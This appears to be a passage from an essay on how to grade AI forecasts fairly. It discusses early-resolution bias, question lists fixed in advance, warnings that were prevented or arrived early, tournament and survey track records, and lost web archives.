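Kokotajlo wrote his scenario for an AI Impacts workshop that he helped organise. If fifty people had written equally serious scenarios and one had come close, luck would be a plausible explanation. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) reports two small workshops and lists only some of the results. It says that writers used "no particular systematic method" to choose an unbiased set of scenarios. AI Impacts' *Fiction relevant to AI futurism*, where the project kept its stories, is also incomplete, and the project's entries are usually drafts.

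A few of the companion vignettes survive. In one from 2021, Katja, presumably the workshop's co-organiser Katja Grace, imagines a hand-sized disc called Pepi that listens to everything and offers advice. Pepi becomes hugely popular from 2025 in the story, but no such device caught on that year. However, Pepi learns first to say what a person would say and then what people are glad to hear, which is roughly how companies came to train chatbots. A grader could judge the vignette wrong about the product but nearly right about the training method.

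*The Language of Bird* is written as a talk given in 2028 about software that translates human concepts into precise definitions. Its author says it is not a likely future and that it assumes most other AI research has stalled, which has not happened. In a comment on the workshop announcement, another participant imagined AI-generated ideologies causing small civil wars, followed by a long stagnation. Those events have not happened either, but the comment gives no dates, so nobody can say they are late.

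These stories received far less attention. According to AI Impacts' workshop page, Kokotajlo's scenario had 596 points on LessWrong and *The Language of Bird* had 45. But it would be unfair to count *The Language of Bird* as a failed forecast, because its author did not expect it to come true. Kokotajlo's is the only surviving story that was clearly meant as its author's best guess for each year, so the other known stories do little to weaken his record. Unpublished drafts could weaken it, but the two workshops were small and probably did not produce many other serious forecasts.

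Other people in Kokotajlo's circle shared his main assumption. *AI takeoff story*, written later in 2021 with his feedback, describes a world in which simple models keep getting smarter as developers make them bigger. That was broadly right, though the story goes too far in saying that data quality hardly matters. Kokotajlo's successes therefore come partly from one widely discussed idea. His more distinctive achievement was working out what developers would do next with large language models.

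Kokotajlo's scenario also inspired a slower one, *The next decades might be wild*, in which AI systems that can plan strategically first appear in the 2030s. Kokotajlo commented that its account of the 2020s was about what he would expect if progress towards general AI stopped completely. It is a better comparison for his scenario than *The Language of Bird* is, because both scenarios were attempts to describe what would happen.

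### Wrong, early or prevented

A warning may fail to come true because the danger was never going to appear, because it has not arrived yet, or because people heeded the warning and prevented the harm. In the third case, the warning was right about what would have happened if people had done nothing, but the track record shows the same non-event in all three.

Suppose experts issue 100 warnings, and 40 of them are good, meaning that the harm they describe will occur unless someone acts. If people take precautions against all 100 and the precautions always work, no harm occurs, and the outcomes are the same for the 40 good warnings and the 60 bad ones. If the precautions work half the time, 20 harms occur and 80 do not, and 20 of those 80 non-events, or 25%, follow a good warning. If the precautions never work, every non-event follows a bad warning. How much a non-event counts against a warning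 therefore depends on how well the precautions worked, which is usually what people disagree about.

Someone who claims that a warning prevented harm should be able to point to an action that people took before the harm was due. The best further evidence comes from places where people did not act. Prevention is a plausible explanation if the harm appeared there, but if it appeared nowhere, the danger was probably smaller or further off than people feared.

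### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but released only a small version because it was worried about misuse. One of the main worries was misinformation. OpenAI published a medium version in May, a large one in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to study risks and benefits.

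By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports that people had discussed using the model for spam and phishing, but that OpenAI had found no cases of this. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could not be aware of every threat. A lack of known cases is weaker evidence that no misuse occurred than a thorough search that found none.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that several researchers replicated the model in whole or in part during 2019, and that one of them, Connor Leahy, announced a plan to release a copy in defiance of OpenAI. People with enough skill and money could therefore get around the staged release, which weakens the case that it prevented the harm. It may still have done so, since researchers who replicate a model are not typical of the people who might misuse it.

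OpenAI's warning may also have been early. OpenAI never gave a date by which misuse would occur. In August 2019, its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* predicted that the problems of large models would grow over time, and in November the company said that misuse would become more likely as the text became more reliable. GPT-2 seems to have done little harm, so the fear about that model was probably exaggerated. The broader warning was about later models, and the evidence from GPT-2 can't show whether it was right.

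A warning can be useful even when the danger is small. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, doubted that GPT-2 deserved "all the fanfare", according to MIT Technology Review. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that AI researchers would need examples of how to handle risky work and that OpenAI was creating one. OpenAI could set that example even if GPT-2 was not dangerous.

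### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Fears about AI misinformation returned before the elections of 2024. In January the World Economic Forum called misinformation the most severe short-term global risk. The EU commissioner Věra Jourová compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb", as Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* recalls. In August the computer scientist Hany Farid predicted that AI misinformation "will definitely impact the 2024 election", in *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (Farid and McIsaac, 2024). He said in the same article that nobody knew how large the effect would be, so even a single deceived voter would arguably make his forecast correct.

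For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate who had lost his voice, for example, openly used an AI copy of it to speak to voters. They estimated that making similar material without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most in each of the other 39 cases. The News Literacy Project, which tracked false claims about the US election, found that "cheap fakes" made without AI were seven times as common as AI content.

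The review makes a good case that AI did not transform misinformation in those elections. It did not measure whether any of the fakes changed votes, though Tech Policy Press cites research by the Alan Turing Institute that found no significant evidence of AI altering results. The cost comparison covers one fake at a time, so it would miss any advantage AI had in producing thousands. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted beforehand that AI would not cause a flood of effective misinformation, so they were assessing their own forecast.

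The *WIRED* database contains only the cases that someone noticed, so the most convincing deepfakes may be missing. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it may be incomplete, and mention a German Marshall Fund list that started earlier and has 133 entries. The *WIRED* database also wrongly included a video that turned out to show a hired actor. Even 133 known cases worldwide is far fewer than the strongest warnings implied.

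People did take precautions against AI election misinformation. R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* counts 20 US states with laws on it, 15 of which passed them in 2024. Google and OpenAI restricted what their chatbots would say about the election. After a robocall imitating President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to stay home, regulators fined the person responsible $6 million, which may have discouraged others.

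Prevention still seems unlikely to explain most of the result. Thirty states had no such law, and most of the laws only required labels, which someone trying to deceive voters could ignore. Public Knowledge's *So Far, the Biggest Threat to Election Integrity in 2024 Isn’t Deepfakes* (2024) noted that many of the rules arrived only weeks before the vote and would probably have little effect. Comparing states with and without laws would help but would not settle the question, because fakes cross state lines online and the states most at risk may have passed laws first.

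Collier and Kokotajlo reach much the same verdict two years later. In their 2026 interview, they agree that AI has affected political discussion less than many people expected. Kokotajlo adds that the effect could be as large as he predicted without anyone realising it, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

### Radiologists

Hinton's 2016 remark that people should stop training radiologists combined a forecast with advice. The Ledger reports that the number of radiologists in the United States rose 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. A 2025 projection has the supply growing by another 26% by 2055, with the shortage continuing. The editors rechecked the entry in August 2026 and kept the verdict of "missed". The remark clearly failed as a forecast about jobs, and because its deadline was 2021, later events cannot change that.

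Hinton's advice makes his forecast harder to grade. If many medical students had followed it, there would have been fewer radiologists, and he might have received credit on the Ledger's employment test for a decline that his own remark had caused, even if the software was poor. Some students may have avoided radiology because of him, but the profession grew anyway. The advice could also have done harm by leaving hospitals that were already short of radiologists with even fewer.

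### Verdicts that expire

In March 2025, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The Ledger marks this as missed, and Keenable cites public estimates of only 25–30% from major companies. But Anthropic has since reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, Infobae, 2026).

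The forecast still missed its deadline. But AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code within 18 months, instead of the predicted three to six, so the miss wasn't evidence that AI was nowhere near that level at any company. Anthropic is probably one of the fastest companies to adopt its own tools, so its figure doesn't show that AI writes 90% of code everywhere.

Marking forecasts only as "missed" hides large differences in how late they were. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 forecast of a computer chess champion within ten years came true in 1997, 29 years late. Amodei's forecast came true about a year late, at least at his own company. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car programme, wanted his 11-year-old son not to need a driving licence at 16. The Archive counts this as a failure because in 2020 Waymo, the driverless service that grew out of the programme, covered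 only parts of Phoenix. By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). A list could show these differences by recording when each event happened, as well as whether it met the deadline.

Warnings without a deadline raise the opposite problem, because nobody can mark them as failed. People had warned for years that AI would help hackers, and OpenAI's discussion of phishing in 2019 was a mild example. A reviewer looking for a large wave of AI-assisted attacks soon afterwards would have found little, but such attacks rose sharply in autumn 2026. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches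 through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of these breaches probably involved AI.

Those who warned about AI-assisted hacking now look early rather than wrong. How much credit they deserve depends on what they said. Someone who predicted a wave of attacks every year from 2019 was wrong several times before being right. Someone who said that attacks would increase once cheap AI agents were capable enough described the conditions fairly well. The British agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. An organisation that took the warnings seriously may therefore have had no breach to report, and its staff could easily conclude the danger had been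 exaggerated.

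## Question lists fixed before the outcomes were known

In July 2021 the forecasting website Metaculus had 41 questions about when some AI development would happen. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the crowd expected. Five of those six developments happened before the date by which the crowd had given them a 25% chance of happening. Anyone who looked only at the resolved questions would have concluded that AI was progressing surprisingly fast.

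Charles Dillon, a forecaster whose analysis Metaculus later said complemented its own, also counted the other 34 questions, whose forecasts were public too. Dillon took the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer could become obvious, and calculated the chance the crowd had given each event of happening by that July. The last column of the table shows the number of questions in each group multiplied by the lowest and highest chance in that group.

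| Crowd's chance of the event by July 2021 | Questions | Happened | Expected to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 5 | 2 | 3.75 to 5 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 | 1 to 1.5 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 | 0 to 7.5 |
| All | 41 | 7 | 5.75 to 16 |

Seven events happened, which is near the bottom of the expected range. In the top three rows, where the range is narrower, four events happened and the crowd expected between 5.75 and 8.5. If anything, the crowd expected AI to move faster than it did. The numbers are small, and comments on one question suggested that the event had happened without anyone recording it, which would make the top row three out of five. So the full list gives only weak evidence of slow progress, but it removes the impression of fast progress.

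Dillon also examined 41 questions that asked whether a development would occur by a stated date, all of which had been resolved. The crowd's probabilities implied that about 17 of the developments would occur, and 11 did. If the crowd had been calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would have been only 2.5%. The questions were probably not independent, since one slow year for AI could affect many of them, so the true chance is higher. With the more cautious forecasts of the crowd's lowest quarter, the expected number falls to about 14, and 11 or fewer is unremarkable.

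The crowd was overconfident in both directions on 16 questions that asked for a number, such as how many papers would appear on a topic. Eight outcomes pointed to faster progress than forecast and eight to slower. Only two of the 16 fell within the range that the crowd gave a 50% chance of containing the answer, when about eight should have.

Some of the non-events had little to do with what AI could do. Scores on one benchmark did not rise, apparently because nobody had tried to improve them. In another case, a result met the technical requirement but had not been submitted to a journal, which the question also required.

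These figures are outdated as a verdict on AI because the forecasts were made well before ChatGPT. Dillon's method is still useful, and later work explains why the resolved questions were so misleading.

### Why events that happen early distort the record

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 AI developments a 10% chance of happening within ten years, spread evenly over the decade. After three years, three have happened, as the forecaster expected. If judges score only those three because they are already settled, the forecaster seems to have badly underestimated all of them. Counting the other 97 as failures is the opposite mistake, because the forecaster then seems to have overestimated the chances, with only 3% of the 10% forecasts having come true.

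Lehmann demonstrated this early-resolution bias with a simulation of 100,000 independent events, each with its own deadline. The simulated forecaster knew the exact probability that each event would happen by any given time. Lehmann measured the forecaster's calibration at ten points in time, using only the events with known outcomes. At the first nine points, the forecaster's probabilities looked too low. At the tenth, when every deadline had passed, they matched the observed frequencies.

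The same thing happens with real forecasts. In August 2024 Lehmann collected all the yes-or-no questions on Metaculus with verified outcomes, a total of 2,018 events and 435,259 forecasts. Only 35 of the events had happened before a deadline that was still in the future. Including those 35, just 1.7% of the sample, noticeably raised the frequency of events for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points.

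The shift is probably larger for questions about when AI will reach a milestone, since many of them stay open for decades. The question about AI winning gold at a programming olympiad could have stayed open until 2079. The final crowd estimate on Metaculus was November 2025, and the answer was February 2025. On its own, this looks like another underestimate of AI progress, but nobody could have counted the forecast as an overestimate while the question was open.

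The remedy is to score only questions whose scheduled date has passed, even if this means throwing away some known outcomes. Metaculus makes this correction in its public track record. Where waiting is impractical, evaluators can ask at the start for a probability for each year. Lehmann gives the example of the US Geological Survey, which in 2008 published the chances of earthquakes in California over the next 30 years. Nobody can fairly grade those forecasts until 2038, but yearly probabilities would have allowed a fair check at any time.

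Forecasters may also change their answers because early events bring early rewards. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider someone who earns a score as soon as an event happens and who cares more about points now than points later. If the event happens early, the score arrives early, so it pays to do well in that case. Let p be the forecaster's honest probability, e the part of it that comes from the event happening early, and r the extra value of an early reward. With a Brier score, the best forecast to submit is

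(p + e × r) ÷ (1 + e × r).

If an AI development has a 20% chance of happening this year and a further 10% chance of happening next year, the honest forecast is 30%. A forecaster who values this year's points 50% more than next year's does best by submitting 36%. This resembles the forecaster's dilemma, except that the forecaster's impatience, rather than the public's attention, gives some outcomes more weight. If only the event's failure to happen can become known early, the forecaster instead has an incentive to submit a number below the honest forecast.

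Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence of this behaviour in data from a real tournament. Removing questions that are not yet due does not help, because the forecasts have changed. Early resolution makes forecasts look too low, while impatience makes them too high. The two distortions could partly cancel out, making a forecaster look calibrated even though their forecasts are too high.

### Questions that never get a ruling

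Even a complete list of questions lacks some outcomes. Metaculus annuls about 8% of its questions, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). About 30% of its yes-or-no questions resolve as yes. Out of 100 such questions, about 28 would resolve yes, 64 would resolve no, and 8 would be annulled. The share of events that happened is therefore between about 28% and 36%, depending on how those 8 would have turned out. The range is much wider for a commentator whose old newsletters are lost.

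The 8% covers all topics, and AI questions may be more likely than most to end without an answer because many depend on scales that companies or researchers can change. One question in the survey of 2025 forecasts that Epoch AI analysed was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of AI persuasion risk from medium to high. The median forecaster gave this a 40% chance. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework, so the question had no answer and the forecasts could not be scored.

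Overdue questions are a less visible problem. After Dillon's study appeared, someone who had written many unresolved AI questions on Metaculus promised to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but had not done so eighteen months later. Dillon could score 41 yes-or-no questions. If all 40 overdue questions had also been yes-or-no, the share of developments that occurred could have been anywhere from 11 out of 81 (14%) to 51 out of 81 (63%).

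More recent questions have also remained unresolved past their due dates. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset on the following* (2022) was due to resolve in August 2025 and was still unresolved that October. Barnett's similar question, *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (2021), resolved on the day it closed, with a score of 94.8%, so the delay was evidently not caused by difficulty in measuring the scores.

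Overdue questions, which have passed their deadline without a ruling, could bring back the bias that Lehmann's remedy removes. Users are likely to ask for a ruling when an AI does something remarkable, but perhaps nobody notices when a deadline passes without incident. An evaluator who keeps only questions past their deadline would still be missing these non-events, because they have no recorded outcome. The website's own data could show whether non-events really wait longer for a ruling.

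### Metaculus's later record on AI

In 2023 Metaculus published its own analysis of 64 yes-or-no and 88 numerical AI questions. On the yes-or-no questions, the crowd's Brier score was 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. A weighted forecast that gives more influence to users with good records scored 0.182. Critics had called the crowd's performance close to chance, based on its score of 0.237 on a smaller set of questions.

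A score of 0.207 is hard to interpret alone, because even a perfect forecaster scores badly on questions close to a coin toss. Metaculus simulated outcomes assuming the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, and the crowd still scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations. The data are therefore consistent with good calibration, though 64 questions are too few to establish it. The analysis covered only resolved questions and gave no count of those overdue or annulled.

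A tournament that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 was a better test of whether forecasters expected too much or too little. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall bias, but forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of new papers. Their overestimates were often large.

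So whether forecasters seemed to have underestimated AI depended on which questions the organisers had chosen. A list of only benchmarks would have shown underestimation, and a list of only paper counts would have shown overestimation. Prieto doubts that some of the other measures had much to do with AI progress. For example, the computing questions included the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and sometimes lack the chips that AI needs.

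### The 2022 tournament

The most cited evidence that forecasters underestimated AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 people answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", who had excellent records in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

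The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the probabilities the two groups gave to four AI outcomes that occurred. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams, and QuALITY is a reading test. The averages for fewer than four outcomes are calculated from the institute's figures.

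| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the mathematical olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of all four | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| Average without the olympiad | 12.2% | 30.0% |
| Average of MATH and MMLU only | 8.3% | 23.2% |

The olympiad question suffers from early-resolution bias. It asked in which year an AI would win gold, so it could resolve in 2025 only if an AI won gold that year. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the AI systems solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. If they had solved four, the question would have stayed open and been left out of the average. It probably would not have stayed open for long, though, since several systems achieved perfect scores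 in 2026, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

The questions about MATH and MMLU are sounder evidence. According to Steinhardt (2023), *AI forecasting two years in*, the tournament asked for the scores in 2024 and 2030, so the 2024 questions would have resolved whatever the scores were. On MATH and MMLU alone, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 8.3%, slightly lower than their average for all four.

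If these figures are the chances forecasters gave of AI scoring at least as well as it did, a calibrated group's figures would average about 50% over many questions. The forecasters therefore underestimated AI substantially, especially the superforecasters. But this result is based on very few questions, and both scores depended on the same general advance in language models.

Superforecasters may have done worse than experts at first partly because they were slower to hear about Minerva, a model that raised the best MATH score from 7% to 50% in July 2022. Steinhardt notes that in the first stage of the tournament, superforecasters put only a 5% chance on a score above 55% by 2024. They raised their forecasts later.

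Another AI question shows how a forecast can fail before its deadline. Superforecasters gave a median forecast of $35 million for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024, and experts gave a median of $65 million. OpenAI's GPT-4 had probably cost about $60 million, so the lower forecast already looked wrong in 2023. Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* called the tournament's forecast "already inaccurate". Nobody could have shown that a forecast was too high until the end of 2024, which is why forecasts of slow progress tend to fail publicly before forecasts of fast progress do.

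Experts gave the four AI outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did, but over the full set of 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that machines would be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

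Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that changed slowly. A review that began with surprising events would have left out most of these questions and made the "no change" rule look useless.

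The claim that forecasters underestimated AI therefore still holds for test scores in 2024. It does not yet extend to the tournament's longer-term questions, since 134 of the 172 were unresolved. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The question could resolve against the superforecasters on any day before the deadline, but it can't resolve in their favour until the deadline has passed.

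Other fixed lists suggest that the underestimate also depended on who was forecasting. In 2021 Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of MATH scores for 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecast for the first date was 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%. But in July 2022, after Minerva's release, Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd both made reasonably close forecasts for June 2023. A separate panel's forecast for MMLU was again far too low.

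Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people made forecasts about AI for 2025. The respondents were unusually enthusiastic about AI, with half expecting machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were nearly exact on two of five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They expected leading AI companies' annualised revenue to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. However, they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did. That last error is easy to overlook because the public's lack of alarm didn't make headlines.

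### Angry Birds and the 2016 milestones

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), their paper on the survey, noted that many of the predicted dates fell within the next decade and would show how reliable the experts were. One milestone was beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. The experts' median date was 2020, and they were 90% sure AI would do it by 2023.

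AI had not done so by June 2023, when Alexander graded the list in *Through a Glass Darkly*. It was the only milestone that fell outside the experts' 90% range. Perhaps few researchers were trying, as with Dillon's neglected benchmark. Either way, an ordinary retrospective would probably leave it out, whereas a fixed list includes it.

The milestones allow the same comparison as Dillon's questions. According to the dates in Alexander's table, AI had reached 11 of them, more of them earlier than expected than later. Another five had not happened, although their median predicted dates were before 2023.

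| Milestones counted | Earlier than expected | In the expected year | Later than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those reached by June 2023 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Those reached, plus those overdue | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Alexander's own tally is six milestones early and six late, but it leads to the same conclusion, that the experts showed no clear bias. Someone who left out the overdue milestones, such as Angry Birds and laundry folding, would have thought the experts were too cautious.

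A fixed list settles which questions to score, but the grades can still be disputed because it is hard to judge what AI can do. Two of the six early successes, transcribing speech as well as a person and building a 3D model from a video, are marked as achieved in one of Alexander's tables and not achieved in another. If they don't count, only four milestones came early.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and this time the experts seemed to do far worse. By June 2023, nine milestones had happened earlier than they expected and none later. But no milestone could have been late yet, because the earliest median date for any of them was 2024.

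The experts' 90% ranges are more informative because they apply to early dates too. The experts had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of happening as early as they did. We would expect a calibrated group to have about three such surprises in 32 milestones. Three of the nine had happened before the survey began, including an AI's victory over professional poker players in 2019, which the experts expected in 2027. These three are evidence of out-of-date knowledge rather than poor foresight.

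ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, accounted for five more, which the experts had expected to take between four and ten years. The error was large, but a single product caused all five surprises, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

Alexander suspects that the 2016 panel was partly lucky. Many respondents may have picked a number of years that sounded right for an easy or a hard task, regardless of when they were asked. If they always say "six years" for a moderately hard task, they will look prescient when asked six years before it happens and foolish when asked a few months before. The predicted date for the median milestone was three years later in the second survey than in the first, about halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years away. A good result on one fixed list is therefore limited evidence of how the same experts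 would do on the next.

Some of the 2016 dates now look much too late. The experts expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that AI agents found formally checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions in 2026. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November meets the experts' standard 40 years early, although a mathematician guided the work. Adding such results to the tally would repeat the early-resolution bias, because a forecast for 2066 can't be shown to be too early until that year has passed.

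The survey also asked for the chance that AI would reach each milestone by 2026. At the end of this year, anyone with the original answers can grade all 32 milestones against the same deadline. The theorems will count heavily against the experts, and the grade will also include any milestones that AI still has not reached.

### Brooks's scorecard and Kurzweil's book

Individuals can also fix a list in advance. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human space travel. He promised to review them every year until 2050 and has done so each January, most recently in 2026. The whole list stays on the page, so readers can see the predictions that are not yet due as well as those that have succeeded or failed.

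Many of Brooks's entries say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Early-resolution bias works against the person who makes these reverse predictions. For example, Brooks does not expect a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. Such a robot could appear next year and prove him wrong, but he can't be proved right until 2048. A sceptic's interim score will therefore include failures before it includes successes from predictions with the same date, unless the reviewer counts only entries whose dates have arrived.

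Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains a chapter of predictions for 2009 and another for 2019, and both lists were fixed when the book went to print. Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 127 of them, or 86%, entirely or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong later organised volunteers to grade the 2009 predictions independently, and they rated fewer than half as true, while the predictions for 2019 did even worse.

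The two verdicts differ because the graders read the wording more or less generously, for instance on whether a device that existed but that few people used counts as a success. Missing failures can't explain the gap, since both reviews started from the same chapter. Grading every prediction in a book removes the bias from missing failures and makes the bias from generous grading easier to see. It doesn't cover expectations that Kurzweil had in 1999 but left out of the book.

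### Questions nobody thought to ask

A list written in advance can include only what its writers thought of. The 32 milestones of 2016 included folding laundry, assembling Lego and composing a hit song, but not drawing a picture from a written description. By 2022 AI image generators were famous. Nobody had asked the experts about image generation, so their track record includes neither a hit nor a miss on it, even though some of them may have expected it.

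The choice of questions also reflects what the organisers care about. Epoch AI describes the 2025 survey as following a worldview in which AI speeds up AI research and creates large risks. About half of the survey's questions concerned benchmarks related to that research, and the rest covered OpenAI's risk ratings, revenue and public concern. None was about schools or medicine, so a forecaster with a poor understanding of how AI would affect either could have come first.

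Software can now write questions in bulk, but its questions also underrepresent some subjects. Bosse and colleagues used AI agents to turn 2,500 news articles and company forecasts into 14,073 candidate questions. Other agents rejected those that seemed ambiguous, hard to check or poor tests of forecasting skill, and 1,499 remained after duplicates were removed. Their topics included court cases, hurricanes and the war in Gaza. AI was not among the twelve main topics, and the researchers acknowledge that starting from news favours current affairs over science and technology.

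This filtering took place before the outcomes were known, so it did not favour questions that later resolved as yes. About 29% did, close to the rate on Metaculus. But it removed questions that were hard to word, and a new technology is hardest to describe before anyone has built it. Because the questions came from news articles, they also leave out AI developments that nobody was writing about.

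When a development nobody imagined occurs, people notice that no question list included it, but forecasters get no credit for rightly ignoring developments that never occur. The number of these non-events has no natural limit, so evaluators can't fill in this part of the missing denominator by searching harder.

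## Lost, altered and deleted records

A published forecast can later drop out of a track record if readers can no longer find it or its wording has changed. Sometimes a server fails, a company reorganises its website, or a blogger stops paying for a domain name. The effect is similar when a page still exists but its owner stops archives from copying it or showing the copy. A forecaster can also quietly delete a forecast or openly retract it.

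Decay, access restrictions and quiet deletion can all remove a forecast from the denominator, but an openly retracted forecast stays in it because readers can see that it existed.

### How fast pages and posts disappear

*When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024), a Pew Research Center study, checked about a million pages that the web archive Common Crawl had recorded between 2013 and 2023. A quarter no longer worked in autumn 2023, including 22% of those from 2021 and 38% of those from 2013. If forecasts disappear at the same rate as other pages, one published in 2013 about the year 2023 had nearly a 40% chance of vanishing from its original address by its deadline.

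Of all the pages, 9% had disappeared along with their entire website. When a personal blog goes offline, its owner's good and bad forecasts disappear together. The other missing pages, 16% of the total, had belonged to websites that still worked. Someone may have removed those pages deliberately, but a redesign can also break old addresses, and the study did not separate the two causes.

Pew counted a page as missing only if the attempt to open it failed in a way that clearly meant it no longer existed. A page whose content had completely changed still counted as available. If a forecaster had replaced "by 2025" with "by 2030", the altered page would also have counted as available.

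Other studies give much higher figures. Old Dominion University's *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024) cites an estimate by the marketing company Ahrefs that 66% of links from 2013 were dead, and attributes the difference from Pew's figure mainly to the choice of sample. The university's researchers sampled 27.3 million addresses from the Wayback Machine, the non-profit Internet Archive's collection of dated copies of web pages. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) reports that about 65% of those addresses were dead in 2023. The sample goes back to 1996, so many of its pages had had more time to disappear.

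Both Pew and Old Dominion drew their samples from pages that an archive had already recorded. A dead page in the Old Dominion sample therefore still has a copy in the Wayback Machine. But neither study could include pages that vanished before any archive found them, and forecasts on obscure blogs are more likely to be among those.

Social media posts disappear faster. Chapekis and colleagues collected 4.8 million posts from Twitter, now called X, in March and April 2023 and checked on them until mid-June. By then 18% were no longer visible. In 60% of these cases the whole account had become private or disappeared, and in the other 40% the author had deleted the individual post.

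Half of the posts that vanished did so within six days. Few AI forecasts come due that quickly, so most of these early losses can't depend on whether a forecast came true. Deleting forecasts after their deadlines would distort a track record far more. The researchers stopped checking after about three months, so their figures can't show how common that is.

The losses were uneven, though. About 21% of posts from unverified accounts disappeared, compared with 9% from verified accounts and 58% from accounts that still had the default profile picture. The deleted posts also tended to come from newer accounts with few followers. An anonymous newcomer's forecast is therefore less likely to survive than a well-known researcher's, even when the newcomer's is better. If Tetlock's finding that famous experts forecast less accurately also holds for AI, the surviving posts would make AI forecasters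 as a group look worse than they were.

### Publishers that shut out the Internet Archive

Archives make up for some of this decay, but since 2025 more websites have stopped the Internet Archive from copying them. Reddit, which hosts a lot of amateur discussion of AI, barred the Wayback Machine in 2025. By April 2026, 241 sites, including USA Today and the New York Times, were denying access to the Internet Archive's crawler, the program that visits and copies pages (Fortune, 2026). In May, *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) reported that American newspaper chains such as McClatchy and Tribune Publishing were also limiting access. The two counts may overlap, so they can't be added together.

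Publishers say they fear AI companies will use the archive to get articles for training models. None had confirmed to Deck and Tameez that this had happened. The director of the Wayback Machine says it has controls to prevent large-scale extraction.

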